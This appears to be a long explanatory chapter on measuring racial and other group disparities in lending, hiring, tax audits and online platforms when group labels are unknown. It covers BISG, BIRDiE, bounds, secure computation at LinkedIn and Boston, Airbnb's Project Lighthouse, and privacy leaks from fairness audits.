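Regression works here because approval depends only on a person's group. Suppose the lender also approves both groups 10 points less often in Eastside, so the rates there are 70% for group A and 50% for group B. The true overall gap is now 26 points, because most of group B lives in Eastside. The approval rate is 54% in Eastside and 76% in Westside. Regression estimates a gap of 36.7 points from that 22-point difference, because it attributes the whole difference between the areas to group membership.

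The table shows this case and two others, with all gaps in percentage points.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Assignment | Weighting | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 20 | 12 | 7.2 | 20 |
| Group, with rates 10 points lower in Eastside | 26 | 22 | 13.2 | 36.7 |
| Area only (60% in Eastside, 80% in Westside) | 12 | 20 | 12 | 33.3 |
| Group, with rates 10 points higher in Eastside | 14 | 2 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

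No method is right in every row, and an auditor who sees only the two areas' approval rates can't tell which row applies.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains what determines these errors. The error from weighting depends on whether group still correlates with approval among people who have the same name and address, or whatever else the auditor used to estimate the group. Weighting understates the gap if members of group B are approved less often than their neighbors in group A, and is exact if neighbors are approved equally often, as in the third row. Assignment has two sources of error, which can cancel out. Differences in approval between neighbors from different groups tend to shrink the measured gap, while differences between members of the same group who live in different places tend to inflate it.

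Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. They estimated applicants' race from location alone and compared the results with those from recorded race. Assignment overstated the gaps between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Some auditors assign a label only when the probability exceeds a cutoff and leave everyone else out. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. A US regulator had used BISG in a case that led to a $98 million fine for a car lender, and critics said the method exaggerated disparities.

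Chasalow and colleagues, whose paper on name lists the previous section described, conclude that assignment shrinks disparities toward zero. They consider a single area and assume that names are unrelated to the outcome once race is known. The measured gap is then too small by a fixed proportion, which is the share of people labeled B who are really A plus the share of people labeled A who are really B. The same arithmetic explains the first row of the table, where each share is 20% and the measured gap of 12 is 40% below the true one. Their conclusion is compatible with the mortgage result, which points the other way, because the mortgage applicants lived in many areas with different approval rates.

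Weighting can also distort a disparity considerably. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, describe a study by Greenwald and co-authors of small-business loan applications on the online marketplace Lendio from 2017 to 2019. Weighting by BISG probabilities gave a racial gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the researchers estimated race from images. Fisher and colleagues call this a 43% underestimate, and Chalavadi and colleagues say "as much as 43%", but the rounded figures give 39%. The image-based gap was also an estimate, so the true distortion could be larger or smaller.

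Unlike an auditor testing a human lender, an auditor testing software knows what inputs it uses. Weighting is exact if the group probabilities take account of every input. The hiring model from earlier sections used only an applicant's district, so weighting by district gives the correct selection rates of 20% for group A and 12% for group B, whereas regression gives group B an impossible rate of −16%. But a résumé-screening model may use hundreds of inputs, and no census table gives the racial makeup of people with each combination of them.

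### Using surnames to separate group from place

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method called Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE). It allows for differences between areas by comparing people with different surnames who live in the same place.

In the second row of the table, the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B in Eastside. Suppose 750 of the Eastside applicants have surnames that make them 90% likely to belong to group B, and the other 250 have surnames that make them 50% likely. The lender approves 52% of the 750 and 60% of the 250. Approval is 8 points lower where the probability is 40 points higher, which implies a gap of 20 points (8 / 0.4) within Eastside, the correct figure. The auditor does the same for Westside, then averages each group's approval rates, weighted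 by where its members live, and gets the true overall gap of 26 points.

Real areas often have too few applicants for this to work, and the regression can produce rates below 0% or above 100%. BIRDiE uses a statistical model that rules out such rates and can pool information across areas. For large datasets, it estimates each group's approval rate, uses those rates to update every person's group probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

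BIRDiE assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share any other characteristics in the model. For party registration, this means White voters named Smith are no more likely to be Democrats than their White neighbors named Thomas. Weighting requires a much less plausible assumption, that White voters named Smith are no more likely to be Democrats than their Black neighbors named Smith. BIRDiE's assumption fails if a recruiter discriminates against particular names. It can also fail when a racial category is broad. Within the Asian category, for example, surnames are related to national origin and income.

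McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina's voter file. The true gap in Democratic registration between Black and White voters was 54.6 percentage points. A standard estimate using BISG probabilities was 24.1 points, while BIRDiE's estimate using the same probabilities was 48.5.

Fisher and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Stratyfy, suggest a simpler alternative of estimating race from the surname alone and using ordinary regression. Leaving out the address stops differences between areas from distorting the result as they do in the table, but makes the estimate less precise.

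BIRDiE also improves the guesses about individuals. In the first row of the table, a Westside applicant starts with a 20% probability of belonging to group B. If the lender rejects the application, the probability rises to 33%, because the lender rejects group B twice as often. The updated probabilities are more useful to someone looking for members of group B, so an auditor has even more reason to delete them afterwards.

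### Ranges instead of single figures

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these assumptions can report a range of possible disparities. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes bounds, developed by Kallus, Mao and Zhou, that include every disparity consistent with what the auditor can observe.

In the first lending case, the auditor knows that 640 people in Eastside and 760 in Westside got loans. As many as 960 of those loans could have gone to group A, which would make its approval rate 96% and group B's 44%. Or as many as 840 could have gone to group B, which would make its rate 84% and group A's 56%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 52 points in group A's favor to 28 points in group B's, so the auditor can't tell which group has the lower approval rate.

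*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) calculates similar ranges by combining separate datasets. A bank might know its customers' savings and occupations, while a census table shows how occupation relates to ethnicity. The auditor works out every way the two datasets could fit together and calculates the disparity for each. This helps protect privacy because nobody has to assign an ethnicity, or even a probability of one, to any customer.

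In 25,000 simulated cases, the range always contained the true gap, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of the possible values as an estimate, because its errors nearly canceled out across the simulations. That would not help an auditor with only one case, because the estimate for a single case was typically off by about 15 points. Wide ranges can still be useful. In one test with real data on income and sex, every possible ratio was below 0.8. The method used only three yes-or-no characteristics, and the computation grows quickly as more are added.

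Elzayn and colleagues get a much narrower range by using weighting for one end and regression for the other. For the lender, the true gap lies between them if two conditions hold:

1. Among people with the same estimated probability, members of group B do no better than members of group A.
2. Within each group, people with a higher estimated probability of belonging to group B do no better than people with a lower one.

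Both conditions hold in the first three rows of the table, and the true gap falls within each range. In the last row, the second condition fails because the lender favors Eastside. The range is 1.2 to 3.3 points, but the true gap is 14 points. A narrow range is therefore not necessarily reliable, and an auditor needs evidence that the conditions hold.

### Racial disparities in US tax audits

Elzayn and colleagues used this approach to find out whether the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which does not collect data on race, audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The researchers, some of whom worked for the IRS or the Treasury, analyzed about 148 million tax returns for 2014, of which the IRS had selected 780,627 for ordinary audits. They also used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected returns from 2010 to 2014, which show how common different errors are among people the IRS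 would not normally check.

The researchers estimated the probability that each main filer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. To test the two conditions, Treasury staff matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records containing self-reported race. Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability, the IRS audited Black people more often. Within each racial group, it audited people with higher estimated probabilities more often. Both conditions therefore held, with the signs reversed from the lending example because an audit is a burden and a loan is a benefit. Less complete matches in six other states gave similar results.

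The weighted estimate of the audit rate was 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The regression estimate of the gap was 1.34 points. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The bounds developed by Kallus and co-authors could not establish which group the IRS audited more.

Most of the disparity arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audited claimants more than other taxpayers, but by the researchers' main calculation these two facts explained only about a fifth of the gap. Around 70% arose because the IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

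The selection was largely automated and did not use race. To find the cause, Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Highest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
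| Highest predicted underreporting of tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underreporting of tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS can't know actual errors before an audit, so those rows are only benchmarks. But the disparity in the table depends heavily on what the IRS is looking for. Its main program for auditing claimants targeted people who claimed too much in credits, often because a child they listed did not qualify. Such mistakes were more common among Black claimants, possibly because the rules suit married couples better. The people who underreported the most tax were mainly business owners hiding income, and they were disproportionately not Black.

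Even with the IRS's goal, perfect predictions would have produced a smaller disparity than the real one, so prediction errors probably contributed. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father.

Changing the goal would recover more tax, but the audits would be harder. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers concluded that the extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, though the IRS might have to do fewer audits at first.

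The IRS later confirmed the findings, according to FedScoop. In 2024 its commissioner, Daniel Werfel, said the agency had dramatically reduced the number of Earned Income Tax Credit audits and changed how it selected them (Fortune, 2024). Treasury's Audit Disparities Subcommittee (2024), an advisory group, called a new system for scoring claimants promising but could not assess whether it would reduce the disparity. In *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024*, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025) found that the IRS had developed and tested two new selection models, but in August 2025 still had no results and had set no measurable goals for reducing the disparity.

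Fewer audits will spare many Black taxpayers but won't by themselves make the selection fairer. If the IRS halved the audit rates in the first row of the table to 1.50% and 0.52%, Black claimants would still be 2.9 times as likely to be audited. The IRS would have to estimate race again to check whether the new models select more fairly.

This study is the best evidence that an audit can uncover a serious disparity without asking the people concerned for their race. It also identified a cause that the IRS could change. But it depended on North Carolina asking voters their race and publishing the answers with their names. It also required a probabilistic estimate of the filer's race for each of 148 million tax returns. Treasury economists handled the steps that involved names and gave the other researchers anonymized results, but this would not stop a later government from using any estimates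 the Treasury kept.

### When inference can establish a disparity

Inference can show that a disparity exists, with few assumptions, if the group probabilities are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose Eastside were 95% group B and Westside 5%, and the lender still approved 80% of group A and 60% of group B. The possible gap would then narrow to between 8 and 28 points, so the auditor could be sure that group B did worse. But such extreme probabilities also make it easier to identify individuals.

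When the probabilities are less certain, the auditor needs evidence that the assumptions hold, preferably from a sample of people whose race is known. The sample can also improve the estimates. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) made estimates more accurate for home loans and voter data by combining census figures with records that included both race and the outcome. An employer could use answers to a voluntary survey in the same way, but if the people who answer are unrepresentative, the correction will be wrong.

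The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of people. With 148 million tax returns, chance hardly affects the result. If the lender had only 750 applicants, split evenly between the original Eastside and Westside, regression would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A sample that size is large enough to detect a 20-point gap, but not the 8-point gap in the hiring example.

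An auditor should report a single figure only with good reason to believe the assumption behind it, such as that the probabilities reflect every input to a model, or that names don't affect its decisions. Otherwise the auditor should report a range, which may show that a disparity exists without showing whether it is large enough to matter legally. For the original lender, weighting and regression put the ratio of approval rates between 0.75 and 0.90. Group B's approval rate is lower, but the auditor can't tell whether the lender meets the four-fifths threshold without finding out some applicants' actual groups.

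## Measuring disparities on encrypted or separated data

Computing a disparity requires combining people's group labels with the decisions about them, but no one has to see both. Secure multi-party computation methods let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Researchers in Boston have used them to measure pay gaps for about a decade, and LinkedIn now uses them to test ranking models for racial bias.

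### Splitting a number into shares

The simplest of these methods is secret sharing, which splits each number into random pieces, called shares, and sends each to a different server. The arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

Suppose one person has the number 7 and another has 12, and they want to learn only the total. The first splits 7 into 45, 90 and 74, which add up to 209, or 7 after subtracting 101 twice. The second splits 12 the same way into 30, 20 and 63.

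| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 7 | 45 | 90 | 74 | 7 |
| Shares of 12 | 30 | 20 | 63 | 12 |
| Sum of the shares | 75 | 9 | 36 | 19 |

Each server adds the two shares it holds, and the three results add up to 19. No server receives either input. Even if servers 1 and 2 pooled their shares of the first number, it could still be anything from 0 to 100, depending on the missing share. All three servers together could recover it, so it stays secret only while at least one operator refuses to pool its shares. The total can also reveal an input, because the person who contributed 12 can subtract it from 19 and learn that the other input is 7.

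If an outside body stores applicants' answers for many employers, a thief could steal them all in one break-in. Splitting each answer between two organizations would help prevent this. Each applicant's browser could code group B as 1 and group A as 0, then split that number into two shares that add up to it modulo a number larger than any possible count. If the modulus is 1,009, a member of group B might send 600 to one organization and 410 to the other, since they add up to 1,010, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,009.

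To find out how many of its 130 selected applicants belong to group B, the employer gives both organizations those applicants' codes. Each organization adds up its shares for those codes and reports the total, say 812 and 227. The sum is 1,039, which is 30 modulo 1,009, so 30 of the selected applicants belong to group B. A thief who broke into one organization would get only random numbers, and a court would need the files of both to learn any applicant's group.

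But the employer could also submit a single applicant's code and get back that person's label. The arithmetic doesn't prevent this, so the organizations have to refuse short lists and pairs of lists that differ by only one person.

### Pay gaps in Boston

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, which works with the mayor's office and local employers, measures pay gaps with a two-share version of this method. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016) built software so that employers with little technical expertise could take part, and describe it in *Secure multi-party computation for analytics deployed as a lightweight web application*.

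Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps* explains the procedure. Each company adds a huge random number to its pay total for each group. It sends the disguised total to the university and the random number to an independent third party, which adds up all the companies' random numbers and passes on only the sum. Suppose three companies pay women $5 million, $8 million and $4 million, and add random numbers of 61, 17 and 90 million. The university receives 66, 25 and 94 million, which add up to 185 million. It subtracts the third party's sum of 168 million and gets the correct total of $17 million, without learning what any one company pays.

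Women earned 12 cents less than men on the dollar in 2025, compared with 21 cents less in 2023. The racial gap widened from 27 cents to 31. These figures, from Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows, Research from BU and City Finds* (2026), cover 125,000 employees at 101 organizations, about 11% of the area's employees.

The narrower gender gap is less encouraging than it looks because women's pay stayed fairly stable while men's fell. Men's average performance pay dropped by 40%. More women had also moved into senior jobs. Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analyzed the data, said they could not explain the fall in men's pay. Employers take part voluntarily, so changes in which employers participated may also have affected the result.

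The method mainly protects employers, who already know their own workers' pay, race and sex but don't want anyone else to see the totals. Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable* credits strong privacy protection with encouraging more than 200 employers to join the council's compact. The claim is plausible, but nobody has compared participation with and without encryption.

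Massachusetts has since extended the approach to the whole state, but the data there is encrypted at a later stage. A 2024 law requires employers with at least 100 workers to send the state a copy of their EEO-1 report. According to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), these arrive as ordinary PDF files, some of them handwritten. The researchers stored the files on computers that had never been connected to the internet, in a room with controlled access, and used secure computation only for the analysis. Anyone who obtained the original forms could therefore read each employer's counts. The Massachusetts Legislature exempted the reports from public-records requests, so competitors and journalists cannot get them that way, but a court might still be able to obtain them.

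### How LinkedIn's system works

Few LinkedIn members have reported their race to the company, and those who have are not typical. About 35% of the White members who answered its survey held senior roles, compared with an estimated 23% of White members overall. The company therefore combines the survey with BISG estimates in a system called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE). *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in detail.

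A testing team holds the race probabilities, and the product team whose model is being tested holds the outcomes. In an example with four members, an outcome of 1 means that the model recommended the person.

| Member | Probability of belonging to group B (testing team) | Outcome (product team) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Weighting each outcome by the probabilities gives group B a recommendation rate of 0.8 / 2, or 40%. The same calculation gives 60% for group A. PPRE produces both percentages without either team seeing the other's column.

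**Preparing the probabilities.** The testing team calculates BISG estimates, randomly changes about one in twenty of the survey answers, and then adds all the survey answers to the estimates. It also lowers any probability above 0.825 so that nobody can pick out the survey answers by looking for near-certain values.

The teams use private matching to line up their tables without showing each other whose records they hold. Both teams encrypt each member's ID, one after the other, with a method that gives the same result whichever team goes first. In a simplified version, each team raises the number to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the ID is 5, the testing team's power is 3 and the product team's is 7. If the testing team goes first, 5 becomes 10 and then 14. If the product team goes first, 5 becomes 17 and then 14. LinkedIn's version uses numbers so large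 that nobody can feasibly work backward to the ID.

The testing team encrypts its IDs once, encrypts the probabilities with a separate key, sends the table to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own table, in which it has encrypted the outcomes and encrypted the IDs once. The testing team encrypts those IDs a second time, joins the rows that match and deletes all the IDs. Because the rows were shuffled, the testing team can't use their order to tell which member each one describes.

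**Adding up encrypted outcomes.** Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while they stay encrypted. LinkedIn uses a kind called Paillier, which encrypts a number m as

(1 + n)ᵐ × rⁿ mod n²

where n is public and r is a fresh random number. Only the product team knows the two prime numbers that multiply to make n, and decryption requires them. If n is 15, one possible encryption of 3 is 53 and one of 4 is 223. Multiplying 53 by 223 and dividing by 225 leaves a remainder of 119, which decrypts to 7.

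Multiplying encrypted numbers therefore adds the hidden ones, and raising an encrypted number to the power of 8 multiplies the hidden one by 8. Most outcomes are 0 or 1, so without the random r, every 0 would encrypt to the same number, and so would every 1. The testing team could then sort the members into two groups. LinkedIn's n has more than 600 digits.

The testing team now decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and converts them to the whole numbers 8, 2, 6 and 4. It weights the encrypted outcomes by these numbers and gets an encrypted sum of 8.

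Turning the sum into an average requires dividing it by the total of the weights, but Paillier can't divide one encrypted number by another. The product team therefore also supplies an encrypted 1 for each member. The testing team applies the same weights to these to get the encrypted total of the weights, which is 20 in this example. It multiplies both sums by the same random number, say 37, and sends them to the product team, which decrypts them as 296 and 740 and divides the first by the second to get 40%.

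The random number is meant to hide the two sums, because the second one shows roughly how many members of the group are in the data. It hides them less well than Osoba and colleagues suggest. If the sums were 801 and 2,003 and the random number were 37, the product team would decrypt 29,637 and 74,111. The largest number that divides both is 37, so the team could divide by it to recover the sums. This works whenever the two sums have no common factor other than 1, which is true of most pairs of large numbers. The leak is fairly minor, since it reveals a group's estimated size and not anyone's race.

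The testing team's side has another small gap. A member with a rare surname in a small zip code may have a unique set of probabilities. A tester who recalculated them could recognize the row and learn that this person was in the product team's file, though not the person's outcome. In 2024, Badrinarayanan and colleagues listed keeping the probabilities encrypted throughout as future work, but the 2026 version still decrypts them.

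### What LinkedIn's tests found

Osoba and colleagues first ran the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers. Across 40,000 simulated searches, its results were within 0.0003 of the correct values. This check was important because the 2024 demonstrations had skipped the homomorphic encryption.

They then tested two working products. The first ranks members, and they checked whether its model had placed people below others who turned out to be less relevant. They compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members, as one group, with everyone else, and found no significant bias in the top six positions. The second recommends items to members, and they found no significant difference in recommendation quality among six racial groups.

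In the second test, every group's score was less than 80% of the average for the product's full test data. The groups can't all be below average if together they make up the full population, so the people in the test must have differed from that population. LinkedIn had left out members outside the US, where BISG doesn't work, and residents of certain states because of their privacy laws. Osoba and colleagues consider these exclusions the most likely cause but did not confirm it. The comparison may still be fair for the members it covered, but it shows little about the people left out.

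The finding of "low bias" also depends on a lenient standard. LinkedIn calculates a range of plausible values for each group by repeating the test on 1,000 random resamples, and reports a disparity only if some of the ranges don't overlap. If two groups' scores each had a margin of error of 2 points, LinkedIn would report a disparity only if the scores were more than 4 points apart, whereas a standard comparison of two separate samples would detect a gap of about 2.8 points.

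A more serious problem is that PPRE weights people by probability, which made a 20-point gap in loan approvals appear to be 7.2 points in an earlier example. Encryption doesn't correct this error. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain race estimates can shrink the measured disparities, and that their ranges don't account for mistakes in those estimates. So the results rule out some large disparities among the members tested, but they are weak evidence that the products treat everyone equally.

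The 2024 version could process two tables of 20 million records in under an hour, so speed is not a major obstacle. But finding bugs that appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable ordinary program. A large company can afford that more easily than the employer with 750 applicants.

### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb has used a tool called Project Lighthouse since 2020 to check whether guests of different perceived races are equally able to book a place to stay. An outside partner looks at guests' first names and profile photos and records the race it perceives them to be. Airbnb says it removes the names, photos and other account details before its own specialist team sees the race labels.

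Airbnb also limits how much the remaining records can reveal, using a rule called k-anonymity. If k is 5, each record must share its potentially identifying details with at least four others, so someone who knows a guest's details can narrow the search to no fewer than five records. If all five had the same race label, that person would still learn the guest's label, so Airbnb also uses p-sensitivity, which requires each such set of records to contain at least p different labels. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) thank reviewers from Harvard's Data Privacy Lab and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. LinkedIn's tests had no comparable outside partner.

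Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports how often guests who tried to book a listing succeeded.

| Perceived race | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 2.7 | 1.4 |

In 2021, Black guests on Airbnb failed to get a booking 8.6% of the time and White guests 5.9%. By 2023, the rates had fallen to 5.2% and 3.8%. The gap therefore shrank from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, which Airbnb describes as "nearly cut in half". Much of it narrowed because booking became easier for everyone. Black guests were 46% more likely than White guests to fail in 2021, and still 37% more likely in 2023.

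Still, the audit led to changes. It showed that guests perceived to be Black or Latino had fewer reviews, which made it harder for them to book, so Airbnb made it easier for everyone on a trip to receive reviews, not just the guest who booked. It also let more guests use Instant Book, which doesn't require the host's approval, and reminded hosts to answer requests. The company gives these changes only part of the credit, and the published figures can't show how large a part.

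Outsiders can't check the figures either. Airbnb originally reported Latino guests' 2021 success rate as 94.4%, based on a sample of 750,000 booking requests, but the 2024 update gives it as 93.4%. If the first number is right, the widest gap that year was 3 points, between Latino and Black guests, not the 2.7 points in the table. The 2023 results were still the latest on Airbnb's website in September 2026.

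### Proofs for outside auditors

LinkedIn and Airbnb each control the calculation in their own tests. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could let an outsider verify the result without seeing the model or the data.

The employer would first publish a commitment to its hiring model, a kind of digital fingerprint that ties the employer to one model without revealing it. It would then compute the selection rates on an agreed set of applicants and produce a proof that, for the committed model, the ratio between these rates is at least 0.8. An auditor could check the proof without access to the model. The employer would also have to prove that its later decisions came from the same model. Otherwise, it could submit a fair model for the audit and use a different one to hire.

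These proofs used to be practical only for very small models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) took 343 seconds to prove a fairness result for a neural network with 47 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They did this by deriving a limit on unfairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, instead of running the model on individual records. That is fast enough for many hiring or lending models, but large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

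A valid proof can still mislead if the employer chooses the data. If the employer tested the hiring model only on applicants from outside the district that lowers people's chances, both groups would have a selection rate of 24%, and the employer could produce a valid proof that the model passed. An auditor therefore needs to choose the test applicants, or at least verify where they came from, and someone still has to obtain their group labels.

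### If the parties cooperate

Each of these systems depends on certain parties not pooling what they know.

| System | Who has to stay separate | What they could learn together |
|---|---|---|
| Boston pay study | The university and the third party | Each company's pay totals |
| LinkedIn | Two teams in the same company | Members' race probabilities and outcomes |
| Airbnb | The company and its outside partner | Guests' perceived race and bookings |

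LinkedIn's separation is the weakest, because both teams answer to the same managers. An executive could tell the testing team to keep its table and give it to the product team, and encryption wouldn't prevent that. Both programs also run on the company's own computers, so an administrator with enough access might copy the keys from memory. LinkedIn reduces these risks by generating new keys for each test and never saving them to disk, so someone who breaks in later won't find the keys to an earlier test.

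PPRE therefore protects well against a curious employee or an accidental leak, but members still have to trust LinkedIn itself. The company already has their names, locations and survey answers, and could estimate their race without PPRE. Using an outside partner, as Airbnb does, makes secret cooperation harder, but it also means that one more organization handles guests' photos. Meta's system for measuring fairness in advertising also involves outsiders.

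### If someone uses the system for another purpose

The calculation in PPRE works for any outcome the product team enters. Instead of recommendations, the team could enter whether each member had shown interest in joining a union and get a breakdown by race. Two organizations could likewise use private matching to find out which employees of one are members of the other, and a government agency could order them to do so.

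This concern is realistic, since in the University of Pennsylvania case the EEOC demanded a list of Jewish employees that the university did not keep. If an agency demanded LinkedIn's past test results, it would get only group averages. But if it persuaded a court to order a new calculation, or to make LinkedIn keep the race estimates from the next test, encryption would not protect members, because LinkedIn itself would be running the system. LinkedIn requires legal approval for each test and prohibits certain measurements, which limits what its own staff can do, but a court could overrule these rules.

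### If the inputs are false

A product team could misuse PPRE just by entering false outcomes. In the example with four members, if the team enters 1 for the first member and 0 for the others, the average is 0.8 / 2, or 40%, for group B and 0.2 / 2, or 10%, for group A. Because the two groups have equal total weights, the team can infer that the first member is four times as likely to belong to group B as to group A.

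A minimum number of records doesn't stop this, because the other members are still in the file. The team would learn little new about most people, since it could already make a BISG estimate from their names and addresses. But for someone who had answered the survey, the result could nearly reveal the answer, which LinkedIn's randomization changes only about 5% of the time. LinkedIn's approval process should deter such a test, but Osoba and colleagues describe no technical check that the outcomes are genuine. The testing team could require a proof that enough members have an outcome of 1, though this wouldn't show that the outcomes were true.

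Honest mistakes are also harder to find in encrypted data. If a Boston company typed $50 million instead of $5 million, the university would see only a random-looking number. The Massachusetts researchers could read the original forms, which they needed to do because some of the 2,294 EEO-1 submissions were illegible, duplicated or in the wrong format. They corrected large errors by hand. A form that rejected implausible totals before encrypting them would catch some mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a company that wanted to lie.

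### Deleting labels or encrypting them

Deleting labels protects people better than encrypting them, provided that no backup survives, because anyone who gets the key can read encrypted labels. LinkedIn encrypts and deletes its estimates of members' race, and it rejected an earlier design that would have kept them in an encrypted table. But it can recreate the estimates at any time, so deletion protects its members less than it would protect someone whose self-reported answer was the only record of their race.

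Secret sharing makes deletion easier to enforce. If two organizations each hold one share of every applicant's answer, either can make all the answers permanently unreadable by destroying its own file, without the other's agreement. It could do this as soon as the audit ended, or if it learned that the other had suffered a break-in. If the two were in different countries, a government would usually need help from abroad to recover the answers. The drawback is that a hardware failure at either organization could also destroy the answers.

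Encryption is more useful than deletion when someone needs the labels again, for example to repeat an audit after changing the model. It is also the only option left if a court forbids deletion, as Judge Saylor did when he ordered colleges to preserve their admissions records. An employer that wants to rely on deletion should delete the labels on a fixed schedule after each audit, because it may no longer be allowed to once a lawsuit begins.

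## What published audit results reveal, and how differential privacy limits it

An employer's published audit results can reveal an employee's group even if the employer encrypts its group labels and deletes them on schedule. Suppose it reports in March that 41 of its employees belong to group B. One person leaves, nobody joins, and in April it reports 40. Anyone who noticed the departure now knows that the person belonged to group B, although neither figure identified anyone by itself. Computer scientists call this differencing, and it works on any two totals that cover the same people except one.

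Leaving a small group out of a report doesn't always hide its results. Suppose a report shows that a model selected 130 of 750 applicants and gives results for every group except one. If the listed groups total 736 applicants and 128 selections, a reader can subtract to learn that the model selected 2 of the 14 people in the missing group.

### Getting labels from bias queries

Some US lenders keep group labels from their model developers, but the developers can still ask the compliance team how large a model's disparity is. *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) showed that the answers can be enough to work out who belongs to which group.

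In the hiring example, the model selects 20% of group A's 500 applicants and 12% of group B's 250, a gap of 8 points. A developer could make a copy of the model that selects one more applicant and ask for the gap again. If that applicant belongs to group A, the group's selection rate rises to 20.2% and the gap to 8.2 points. If the applicant belongs to group B, that group's rate rises to 12.4% and the gap falls to 7.6 points. The two models are almost equally accurate, so the second request would not look suspicious.

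By repeating this for each applicant, the developer could label all 750. If one group is small, the developer needs far fewer queries. In each query, the developer changes everyone's score by a tiny random amount, then uses compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. The number of queries needed is proportional to k × log(n/k), where k is the size of the small group and n is the total number of people. For 15 people out of 750, that is about 59 times a constant that depends on the method.

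Reporting the size of the gap without its direction does little to protect privacy, because the developer can still sort people into two groups and usually tell from the groups' sizes which is which. Rounding to whole points would hide the change in the hiring example, since 8.2 and 7.6 both round to 8. But in a group of 15, one extra selection moves the rate by nearly seven points, which rounding wouldn't hide.

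### Leaks from models trained to be fair

A company that finds a disparity may use the group labels to train a fairer model, and that model can then leak information about the people in its training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020) studies membership inference, or working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If every record belongs to someone with a criminal conviction, for instance, learning that a person's record was included reveals that they have one.

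A model usually makes smaller errors on its training records than on new ones. An attacker can therefore guess that a record was in the training data if the model's error on it is below some cutoff. Chang and Shokri tried this on 2,500 artificial records, of which about 50 belonged to the smallest subgroup. For that subgroup, the attacker guessed correctly 61.8% of the time with an ordinary model and 69.2% with one trained to have equal error rates across groups, compared with 50% for random guessing. The attacker's accuracy on the other three subgroups barely changed. The fairness requirement pushed the model to do well on a subgroup with very few records, which it did partly by memorizing them.

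Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploiting Fairness to Enhance Sensitive Attributes Reconstruction* that just knowing a model is fair can help an attacker infer people's sensitive attributes. Suppose an employer announces that its model selects both groups at the same rate. An attacker knows which 150 of the 750 applicants it selected, and has guessed each applicant's group from their name and address. By these guesses, the model selected 108 of 500 people in group A (21.6%) and 42 of 250 in group B (16.8%). Since the true rates are equal, some of the guesses must be wrong. The attacker can equalize the rates with the fewest changes by moving ten selected applicants from A to B, which brings both rates to 20%. The attacker moves the ten whose labels are least certain.

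This kind of correction made attackers' guesses more accurate in tests on three datasets. It also worked well when the attacker had to estimate the model's fairness.

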